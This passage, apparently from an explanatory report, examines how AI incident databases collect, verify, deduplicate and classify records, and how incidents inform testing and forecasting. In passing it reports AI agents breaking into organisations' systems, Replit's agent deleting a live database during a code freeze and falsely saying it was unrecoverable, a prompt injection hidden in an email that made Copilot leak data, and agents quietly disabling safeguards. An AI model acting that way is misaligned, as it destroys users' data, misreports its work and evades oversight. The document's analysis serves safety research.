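Companies told some victims much sooner than others. Once a company knew that its agents had entered a particular organisation's systems, it took one day to notify the victim in the Hugging Face case, three days in Anthropic's first three cases, and at least 29 days in the Medicare case. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and the FBI was involved, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. Services Australia did not know about the intrusion, so it could not press for answers. It would be a bad sign if companies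 were quicker to notify victims who already knew.

Almost everything in these accounts also comes from the companies. They hold the records, decide what to search for and choose what to publish. Anthropic's first search missed an incident even though it was trying to find them all, and OpenAI chose not to disclose the wiki case until a news agency did. The 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October are therefore a minimum. Some of the increase in known incidents over the summer must come from companies searching harder, so the increase is weak evidence that agents were behaving worse in September than in May.

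### Does US guidance neglect the victims?

In October, NIST and two partner agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agent incidents. In a 3 December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

The practices do cover victims, since they require companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and give outsiders a way to report what an agent has done to them. They are mainly for developers because only a developer can stop its own agent at the source. An organisation under attack from an AI agent can also use much of the existing security guidance, because it has to lock accounts, preserve evidence and restore systems whether the intruder is a person or a program.

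These replies are most convincing for a victim like Hugging Face, which found the intruder itself. They are much weaker for Services Australia and for the two companies that had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. An organisation can't use a response plan until it knows it has an incident, and under voluntary guidance it may have to wait until the developer decides to contact it. The criticism is right on this point, and the Medicare case is good evidence for it.

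Potential victims could also do more to prepare. Services Australia took a day and a half to open OpenAI's email and several more days to confirm the flaw. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. An agency could have someone watch its security inbox at weekends and decide in advance who calls the developer. The developer could telephone as soon as it finds the break-in, say which system its agent entered and when, and send the explanation later.

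## How are AI incident databases built?

The companies behind the agent incidents of 2026 had logs of what their agents did. The people who run public incident databases rarely have such logs. They work from news stories, court filings, regulators' notices and whatever companies publish, and turn these into records that other people can search and compare. Five collections do this in different ways:

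- *AI Incident Database:* anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to publish.
- *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor:* the OECD's software collects news stories, and language models sort them.
- *AIAAIC Repository:* editors compile incidents and controversies that involve AI, algorithms or automation by hand.
- *MIT AI Incident Tracker:* researchers use a language model to relabel the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and collect none themselves.
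- *Agent Incident Registry:* Enkrypt AI, a company, published this collection in September 2026. It covers only events that involve AI agents.

One case from July 2025 appears in at least four AI incident databases. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an AI agent that writes and runs code on the platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

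### Finding candidates

The AI Incident Database invites people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies. According to the database, its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous submitters together. Having one person contribute so many probably makes the records more consistent, but it also means that the number of incidents added depends partly on how much time Atherton has.

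The OECD's monitor depends on a news service called Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same story into an "event". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 events a day relate to AI, and around 10 of them are incidents or hazards.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and other incident databases. According to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), its staff gather leads by source and never by type of attack. This is a sensible rule, because searching for "prompt injection", for example, would over-represent prompt injections in the registry.

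Most of these searches favour English. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, acknowledged that the AI Incident Database reflected the largely English-speaking places its submitters came from, and the Registry's curators also searched in English. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with the dataset in *RiskNet*. They started from 674 million news articles in many languages and added several Chinese collections, one with 8.8 million articles. Software first looks for any of about 100 AI-related terms, and a language model then separates reports of specific events from general discussion of risk.

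The collections also draw on one another. The MIT tracker consists entirely of records from the AI Incident Database, RiskNet includes those records, and the Registry's curators search them. Entries for the same event in all four may therefore originate with one editor who read one article.

### Checking the sources

For each new incident, editors of the AI Incident Database choose a *baseline report*, the source that best establishes what happened. Atherton and McGregor prefer a primary document, such as a court filing or recall notice, or failing that, an independent news report with clear sourcing. A social media post is acceptable if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. Editors save the full text of each source, because web pages disappear, and must leave its wording unchanged.

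The Registry has a stricter minimum, requiring a curator to retrieve at least one source and copy out a sentence that establishes the event. Kumar and colleagues did not admit 52 leads for which they could not retrieve support, and excluded them from all their statistics. They rate 457 of the admitted records as high-confidence and 30, which rely on secondary reporting, as medium-confidence. They note that a quotation proves that a source made a claim, but not that every detail of the claim is true.

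The OECD does not verify the articles in its monitor. Software picks three articles for each summary from different outlets, based on how highly the outlets rank in their own countries, and a language model writes the summary. But all three outlets may have taken the story from the same source. Coverage of the Replit case, for example, relied heavily on Lemkin's own posts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) attributes the central claim to Lemkin, and five articles like it would not independently confirm that claim.

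### Deciding whether an event qualifies

Atherton and McGregor require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm in which AI played an important part, and enough evidence to support the record without speculation. The Replit deletion easily meets these criteria. A data leak from a company's AI programme would be outside the database's scope if ordinary access controls failed and no AI component played a part.

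The OECD uses language models to make the same kind of decision. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each event's articles individually, and the majority determines the event's final classification. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard.

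These repeated checks are necessary because so few events qualify. If the models wrongly accepted just 1% of the roughly 990 irrelevant events each day, they would add about ten false records, as many as the monitor's whole daily intake on the OECD's lower figure. The method the OECD describes uses OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models could presumably do better.

The Registry is narrower than the others in that it excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, and systems that only rank people or decide who is eligible for something, so it would have no record of a biased loan model. But it is also broader, because it includes weaknesses that researchers found before anyone exploited them. Of its 487 records, 199 are responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities and 86 are research demonstrations. Only five of these 285 involved actual harm.

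In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues mark the Registry's record of this as a *demonstrated capability* because no source documented harm to a customer. They mark the Replit deletion as *realised harm*. In the AI Incident Database, the Copilot finding would normally be an *issue*, the category for risks with no associated harmful event.

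The AI Incident Database separates incidents from issues, and the OECD separates incidents from hazards. Enkrypt AI argues that most public incident lists mix actual harm with demonstrations, which makes their counts meaningless. This seems unfair to these two lists, which are the best known, though anyone who adds their categories together loses the distinction.

### One event or several?

In the AI Incident Database, a *report* is a source document, and an *incident* is a short account of an event that the editors write and attach reports to. For example, if a local paper covers a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator opens an investigation a month later, the article and the regulator's notice are two reports on the same incident.

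Editors also record *variants*, which are separate events that involve the same AI system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. If Replit's agent deleted another customer's database in a similar way, that would probably be a variant of the Lemkin case. Google's Gemini CLI, another coding tool, reportedly deleted a user's files in the same month, but because it is a different system, editors recorded a separate incident and linked the two. People can submit variants that no outside source has reported, which makes common failures easier to record but weakens the evidence.

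Some events get more than one record on purpose. Atherton and McGregor allow an entry for a disinformation campaign alongside an entry for one deepfake within it, if both are useful to people searching. Anyone who counts incidents will then count that deepfake twice.

The OECD's software compares the summary of each new event with the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, then uses a language model to check whether any of them describe the same event. The software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, so a case that returns to the news with a lawsuit or an official finding could have several entries.

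Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records. Software suggested duplicates by looking for shared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and similar titles, and a curator checked every suggestion. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record counts once, however many people the event affected, so a single deleted database has the same weight as a malware campaign with thousands of downloads.

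### What the totals count

AIAAIC appears to have nearly three times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of incidents from the AI Incident Database in its tracker at 1,600. Zhang and colleagues give about 5,000 reports for that database and over 4,500 for AIAAIC. These two figures aren't directly comparable because, according to Kumar and colleagues, an AIAAIC entry is an incident or controversy rather than a single article.

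| Collection | Who selects the entries | What one entry is | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | A harmful or nearly harmful event | About 1,600 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Language models | An incident or hazard in the news | 10 or 30 new entries a day |
| AIAAIC | Human editors | An incident or controversy | Over 4,500 |
| MIT tracker | Nobody: it takes every incident from the AI Incident Database | The same incident with new labels | 1,600 |
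| Agent Incident Registry | A curator | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | 487 |

The OECD's methodology page gives its monitor's output as around 10 entries a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. Even the lower figure is about 3,650 a year, more than twice what the AI Incident Database has gathered since it opened to the public in 2020. Most of the gap is probably because software scans the news for the monitor every day, while the database relies on a handful of editors, though including hazards and splitting single events into several entries must also add to it.

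### What editors cannot settle

Some of the difficulty comes from the incidents themselves. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven years of editing and describes four recurring problems.

AI incidents can be hard to date and count. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders cannot tell exactly when the algorithm came into use, and the harm had no clear end, since some children went into foster care. Database editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family.

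Repeated failures are also hard to catalogue. A chatbot with millions of users can give thousands of them the same kind of false answer. When a US regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, the reports grouped the crashes without enough technical detail to tell them apart.

Other harms are spread across a society. In one incident in the database, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to identify anyone harmed by a single recommendation. Editors include such cases, but Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

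Finally, some facts are permanently lost, for example because a company did not keep the relevant logs or someone destroyed them. Editors must also judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe directly. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a law requiring reporting would leave gaps. They recommend recording uncertainty openly instead of waiting for certainty, as investigators in aviation and cybersecurity already do.

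### Can software match reports to incidents?

When a new report reaches the AI Incident Database, an editor has to check whether the event is already in it. This can be hard because reports of the same event may differ. After a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline reported that 54 workers were treated and another that 24 were sent to hospital.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could suggest which incident a report belongs to. The researchers used an October 2024 copy of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. A language model turned the text of each report and incident into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The software then ranked all the incidents by their similarity to the report. The researchers trained several models on three-quarters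 of the data and tested them on 475 reports.

The best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports, missing it for about nine reports. A standard keyword search did so for 58.4%. With titles alone, the best model's score fell to 77.2%, understandably, given headlines like those about the warehouse. The length of the description made little difference. In a separate test, more training data raised the score from 92.1% to 95.3%. Russo and colleagues call the improvement consistent, although the score fell to 88.3% partway through.

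Checking three suggestions instead of 815 incidents saves an editor a lot of time. But every test report belonged to an incident already on the list, so the study did not test the harder decision of whether an event is new. Editors had also written the incident descriptions from the attached reports, perhaps including some of the test reports, which would make those reports easier to match than new ones. Russo and colleagues have not tried the system in the database's daily work.

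### Labels for harm, cause and risk

Labels let readers search a list of 1,600 incidents for, say, every case in which an AI system caused a financial loss. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three sets of labels, from three groups with different interests.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed a taxonomy of harm. It separates *tangible* harm, which is observable, such as an injury or a financial loss, from *intangible* harm, such as a violation of rights. It also distinguishes between harm that occurred, near misses, and harm that might occur later. Annotators had applied the taxonomy to 214 incidents by the time Paeth and colleagues wrote. Clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among the annotators but did not end it, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed.

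The *Goals, Methods, and Failures* taxonomy (GMF) covers technical causes, recording what a system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", and save the passage and reasoning that support it. For the Replit case, an annotator could enter code generation as a known goal. News reports seldom establish why an agent ran a particular command, so the technical failure would probably have to be marked "potential". A later reader with better evidence could change the label to "known". GMF, which annotators had applied to 188 incidents, does not suit most deepfake scams, because the software did what its user wanted.

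The third set contains two taxonomies from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from earlier research. The *causal taxonomy* covers whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The *domain taxonomy* sorts risks into seven areas, such as misinformation and privacy, with 23 subdivisions.

A language model applies the MIT labels, so they cover every incident. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool first worked. In one step, the model summarised an incident, identified the harms and chose the risk labels. In a second step, it rated the severity of each harm using only structured facts about it, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. The tool also stored a short justification for each decision. The tracker now rates severity for 13 categories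 of harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, up from 10 in 2025.

In spot-checks, Mylius found that around 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from the rating a human would give. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has not yet completed a systematic study of the tool's accuracy. The tool's labels are good enough for finding cases to read, but a researcher publishing a table of severe incidents should check each one.

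The three sets can coexist because people use them to answer different questions about the same event. A legislator may want to know who suffered, an engineer why the system failed, and a risk manager which known risk materialised. McGregor argued in 2021 that reasonable people will classify an incident differently, and that the database should therefore not offer a single authoritative version. Each taxonomy is attached to the same incident number, so a new one can be added without changing the others.

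Adding categories to a database doesn't provide the facts to fill them, though. The Registry has useful fields for how independently an agent acted, what started the event, which safeguards existed and whether they held. But for 390 of the 487 records, the sources contained no information about how the safeguards performed. The field for the agent's access to tools reads "unknown" in every record.

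### Corrections

Editors of the AI Incident Database can add reports, revise descriptions and fill in names as they emerge. If a supposed deepfake turns out to be a genuine recording, they may reclassify the incident or remove it. They also merge duplicate names for the same company, so a company's incident count can change without any new incident. Researchers who use these counts should note when they downloaded the data.

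Records in the Registry have permanent numbers, so a citation still works after a correction. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first curator's labels, so the check helps catch mistakes but doesn't show whether two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data in September. Until it is, a company that disputes its record must take the dispute to an organisation with a commercial interest in agent failures.

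### The Replit deletion in three databases

The Replit case is *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) in the OECD's monitor, and AIR-2025-0061 in the Registry.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Who wrote it | A human editor | A language model | A human curator |
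| Damage | "Significant data loss", with a delayed recovery | "Permanent data loss" | Realised harm |
| Main labels | AI responsible; unintentional; after deployment; lack of capability or robustness | Economic or property harm; reputational harm | Semi-autonomous agent |

The first column shows MIT's labels, which a machine applied. The Registry's label means here that the agent ran several consequential commands without asking for approval each time, but within a task that Lemkin had given it. Kumar and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems such as a bot that continually chooses and publishes its own posts.

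The most important difference is in how the entries describe the damage. According to Incident 1152, the agent wrongly claimed that the earlier version of the database could not be restored, which delayed recovery. The OECD's explanation of why the case counts as an incident refers to permanent loss. The monitor's language model writes each explanation only once, when the event is added, so it may have relied on early articles that repeated the agent's claim. An insurer who read only the OECD's entry could greatly overestimate the loss.

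The human entry has faults too. It lists "Replit AI agent" and "vibe coding platform" in the developer field, which Atherton and McGregor's current guide reserves for people and organisations. They say this type of error is among the first to fix in older records.

The page for Incident 1152 also lists similar cases. Software compared the texts and suggested a security robot that fell into a fountain, a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake, and a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. An editor chose the Gemini CLI deletion, the only close match on the page.

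## Can past incidents help anticipate new AI failures?

Incident records can help people anticipate failures in three ways. An investigator can identify the causes of one failure and look for them elsewhere. A tester can turn a past failure into a test for other systems. An analyst can count records to see which failures are becoming more common. Today's public records are most useful for designing tests. They usually lack the detail needed to establish causes, and their totals are a poor guide to trends.

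### Finding the causes of one failure

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method for investigating failures of AI agents. They borrowed the idea from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes that can run from an airline's management to a pilot's mistake. For agents, they look for three kinds of cause:

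- *System factors* stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include its training data and feedback, its learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its users and tools.
- *Contextual factors* vary from one use to the next. They include the wording of the task, the tools available to the agent and the information it comes across.
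- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent does with all this. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

An agent adding a payment system to a website might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscribers pay every month, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or forget to handle errors. Ezell and colleagues call these mistakes "cognitive" because of how they look from outside, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

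Investigators need different records for each kind of cause.

| Kind of cause | Most useful records |
|---|---|
| System factors | System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation and change logs |
| Contextual factors | The user's prompts, the material the agent read, details of its tools and their errors |
| Cognitive errors | The agent's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

The agent's reasoning and actions can also help with the other two kinds of cause.

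Ezell and colleagues tried the method on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The system factor was scaffolding that neither caught the instructions nor stopped the data from leaving. The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

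These two errors might need different remedies. Marking outside text more clearly might help if Copilot misidentified the source of the instructions, but would do little if it identified the source correctly and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories leave out the logs, the model's reasoning and the design of the defences. Outsiders therefore cannot establish which error occurred or judge how much risk remains. Developers of similar assistants can usefully learn from the advisories to expect hidden instructions in emails, but they cannot learn which defence failed or why.

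The company may also lack the evidence by the time anyone asks for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if they broke its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. A 30-day limit protects privacy, but many failures take longer to discover. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or could do more harm, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

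Full access to records does not guarantee that the cause of a failure can be found either. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had all its own records, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. An agent's written reasoning can also be misleading about why it acted.

### What press reports can teach

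A single well-documented incident can reveal many sources of risk. The researcher Carl Macrae studied the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian and identified 24 sources, some technical and others organisational or cultural. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published detailed reports on the crash.

Most AI incidents have no such investigation, and the press seldom has the technical facts. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth's team, in which a vehicle has one accident when it brakes unexpectedly and another when it misreads a stop sign. A database could easily label both as collisions that caused injury, although an engineer would have to fix a different fault in each case.

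Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and their 4,743 associated reports. Sean McGregor, who started the database, had hoped that developers would learn from one another's failures as the aviation industry does. Since 2023 the database's editors have tried to add technical detail by tagging official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found that in only five of the 163 tagged reports had a developer or deployer issued an official statement. Each time, the company promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what it had learned or would do differently.

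Press reports are better evidence of how people react to an incident. In 2023, after an alarm about AI-made nude images of students at a New Jersey high school, reporters covered how parents, the school, police and legislators responded. Two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Someone drafting a law could use this coverage to see where victims had no legal recourse.

Richards and colleagues also found that incidents with an identifiable company did not attract more responses. The developer and deployer were the same known organisation in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents in which neither was known, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with responses. This is partly because, when no company was known, the editors tagged reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators as "responses". The figures are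 therefore better evidence of public demand for action than of companies avoiding blame.

### Turning incidents into tests

Testers can check whether another agent would delete a live database, as Replit's agent did, without knowing exactly why Replit's agent did it. They can give an agent a coding task and a copy of a database, announce a freeze on changes, introduce an ordinary fault, and see whether the agent leaves the data alone. Anthropic similarly used published details of the Hugging Face break-in to build a simulation.

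Researchers can also use records of past failures to find what existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their Agent Incident Registry with InjecAgent, a *benchmark* (a standard set of test tasks) for AI agents. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, one for each combination of 62 attacks and 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the material the tool returns.

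Kumar and colleagues sort the places where agents fail into 12 "surfaces", such as coding agents, browser agents and memory stores. By their count, InjecAgent's cases cover only three: 434 resemble work done by an enterprise assistant, 434 by a browser agent and 186 by a coding agent. The Registry also contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which did real harm. Some agents ran destructive commands and others published material without being told to, which an agent could still do after passing every test in InjecAgent.

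The figure of 92 overstates the gap, though. The Registry's breakdown implies that 44 of these failures involve physical machines that do not use generative AI, which InjecAgent was never meant to test. In another ten, the AI system did not take the action itself. That leaves 38 failures by generative AI agents, of which 34 did harm. This is still a serious gap for anyone who treats a good InjecAgent score as general evidence of safety, but it is a weaker criticism of the benchmark itself, which was designed to test one kind of attack.

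To fill the gap, Kumar and colleagues suggest tests without an attacker that vary an agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system and the chances to recover from a mistake. They audited only one benchmark, but they note that AgentHarm, another well-known one, also leaves out agents that do damage while trying to help, because it tests whether agents refuse harmful requests.

Developers can miss whole categories of harm as well as particular tests. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from Hugging Face as of July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. Rao and colleagues compared the risks in the remaining cards with 967 risks from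 researchers in MIT's AI Risk Repository and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Type of risk or harm | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

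The developers concentrated on bias and toxic content (44%) and on technical failures and limitations (37%). This was reasonable, since the two categories also made up about half of the incidents. But they rarely mentioned malicious use, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. When they did mention it, the warning could be too vague to show a tester what to try. For example, one card for a video-generation model noted that it "outputs realistic faces".

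The incidents come mainly from the news, so the last column does not show how common each harm is in the world. News outlets favour striking stories, such as a scammer posing as a film star to take someone's savings. A language model also did most of the sorting, and it agreed with human labels for 83% of the risks on which Rao and colleagues checked it. Many developers may have omitted fraud because their models are of little use to fraudsters.

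Rao and colleagues do not take the low figure for socioeconomic and environmental harm as evidence that researchers worry about it too much, because such harm builds up slowly, is hard to trace and seldom makes the news. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore a poor reason to drop a test, even though a recorded incident is a good reason to add one.

### Why a count is not a rate

The share of Registry records in which AI agents did real harm is a weak guide to whether agents are becoming more dangerous, because it depends mostly on what kinds of record the Registry contains.

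| Type of record | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and attempted attacks in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Failures with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Realised harm is involved in 38% of all records, but in 89% of events in the field (179 of 202) and less than 2% of disclosures and demonstrations (5 of 285). If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same share involving harm, the Registry would have 772 records, 189 of them with realised harm. The overall share would drop to about 24% without any change in how dangerous agents are.

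A few busy publishers can have a similar effect. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. One independent research site is the first source for 75 of the 336, and none of those 75 involve realised harm. Excluding that site would raise the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%.

The same problem can make a false pattern look convincing. In this group of 336, the share with realised harm is 8% for simple assistants, 8% for agents that need approval for important steps, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but these records are not good evidence of it, because researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up most of the records on assistants and a much smaller part of those on fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated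 the shares for the whole Registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of records, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

Calculating a failure rate requires a *denominator*, the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. Even a complete list of failures would not provide this. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, illustrate this with self-driving vehicles in the United States. Recorded crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but by their estimate the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

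The crash figures are reliable because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. The 2025 mileage is rougher because Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and from Waymo's uncertain market share. They estimate a 91% chance that the crash rate really fell while driving increased.

Their other main example has a much weaker denominator. They estimated how often US users talked to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. Such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On these figures, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, so chatbots became safer per conversation, but total harm still grew.

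Incident databases give a very different impression of 2024 and 2025. Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. Matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from eight to 77, but many were duplicates or general articles about the problem. Without those, the monitor had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

The estimates for chatbots are still shaky. They rely on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on the company's tests of its own models. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the true share of bad responses was probably lower in both years. Mengesha and colleagues also applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. They estimate a 59% chance that use grew while the rate of harm fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. They could not classify the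 trend for the other 32%.

Mengesha and colleagues could conclude even less about attacks. They labelled the trends for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies and for deepfake scams "unclassifiable", because there is no good count of attempts. Someone who sends fake voice messages, for example, does not report how many people weren't fooled. The label is more useful than a confident guess because it shows a government which data to collect.

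### Which incidents reach the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a public record. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, record it and pass the record to someone who will report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each step compound. An incident with a 90% chance of passing each step has a 53% chance of reaching the database, while one with a 50% chance at each step has less than a 2% chance. When a chatbot insults English-speaking users and the story goes viral, the chance at each step may be close to 90%. When a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, the chance may be below 50%, since the people it rejects may never learn why.

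Technical failures are also easy to miss. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that deceive or covertly work against their users, notes that news coverage favours emotional stories and serious harm such as deaths. An agent that quietly disables a safeguard may not be newsworthy, even though researchers looking for early warnings would want to know about it.

Editors' habits also affect what an incident database contains. The AI Incident Database has seven incidents that involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues think this may partly reflect the interests of a small team of editors. The number of reports on an incident doesn't measure public attention either. According to Richards and colleagues, one prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles when new ones had nothing to add or when time ran out.

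An analyst can reduce the effect of such biases by comparing periods instead of relying on totals. If a database always misses nine out of ten incidents of some kind, twice as many records still means twice as many incidents. But this works only if the bias stays the same, and it changed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic began searching their old records.

### Nowcasting and forecasting

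Epidemiologists also work with late and incomplete reports. They use *nowcasting*, which means estimating the present situation from the reports that have arrived so far. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to do the same for AI incidents in three steps:

1. *Correct for delay.* Reports on the 75 self-driving incidents in their data came an average of 170 days late. Suppose that a database normally has only 40% of a month's incidents three months later. If it has eight so far, the true number is probably about 20.
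2. *Divide by use.* For self-driving cars they used miles driven in California. No such figure exists for deepfakes, so they used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and gave older popularity less weight.
3. *Adjust for attention.* For deepfakes, they used Google searches to separate a rise in incidents from a rise in media interest.

The next step is to place each type of incident in one of six phases, which run from "no evidenced occurrence", through rapid growth, to a final phase in which incidents are rare and under control. A government might monitor incidents more closely in the early phases and require reporting or audits during rapid growth.

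Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate for this task. For example, the self-driving data contained only 75 incidents over 128 months, and more than half of those months had none. The model sorted the months into six levels of risk to match the framework's six phases, although there were too few incidents to distinguish six levels. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend that a panel of experts make the final decision, using the models as one source of evidence.

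This is sensible, but it makes mistakes harder to detect. For self-driving cars, an outsider can compare the panel's decision with the collision reports that California requires. Deepfakes have no comparable record, so a panel could be wrong for years and no one could show it.

The public may also mistake an informal judgement for a measurement. Abraham and colleagues give an example from early 2026, when the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a headline in *The Guardian* attributed a similar conclusion to a "study". McGregor worked on both the Abraham and Mengesha projects. At NIST's May workshop, McGregor called nowcasting possible but "super hard" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

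Forecasting is harder still, since it means estimating how many incidents will happen later. Sidhu and colleagues note that forecasting incidents is well established in epidemiology, aviation and shipping but has barely begun for AI. Those fields have long records, and aircraft and ships change slowly, whereas AI models can change within weeks. In the chatbot example, Mengesha and colleagues put the share of bad responses from ChatGPT's default model at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. A forecast made that July from the previous 18 months would have been wrong by the autumn.

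For now, forecasts seem most promising for frequent failures in systems whose use is also measured, so that crashes, for example, can be counted per mile driven. Insurers and city governments could use such forecasts. Forecasting is much less likely to identify a kind of failure that has not happened yet.

### Failures of a new kind

Mengesha and colleagues state that their method will not identify new ways AI causes harm. An analyst has to define a harm before counting it. Russo and colleagues' matching software has a related limit, because it will suggest the nearest old incident even if nothing like the new event has happened before.

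Incident records may still help when parts of a new failure are familiar. Few people had planned for agents working together to break into a company, as they did at Hugging Face. But Ezell and colleagues would class the flawed shared service and the possibly unsolvable tasks as contextual factors. Without foreseeing such an attack, a developer can still check whether the test environment has any path to the internet and whether every task can be solved. A list of causes is therefore likely to stay useful longer than a list of events.

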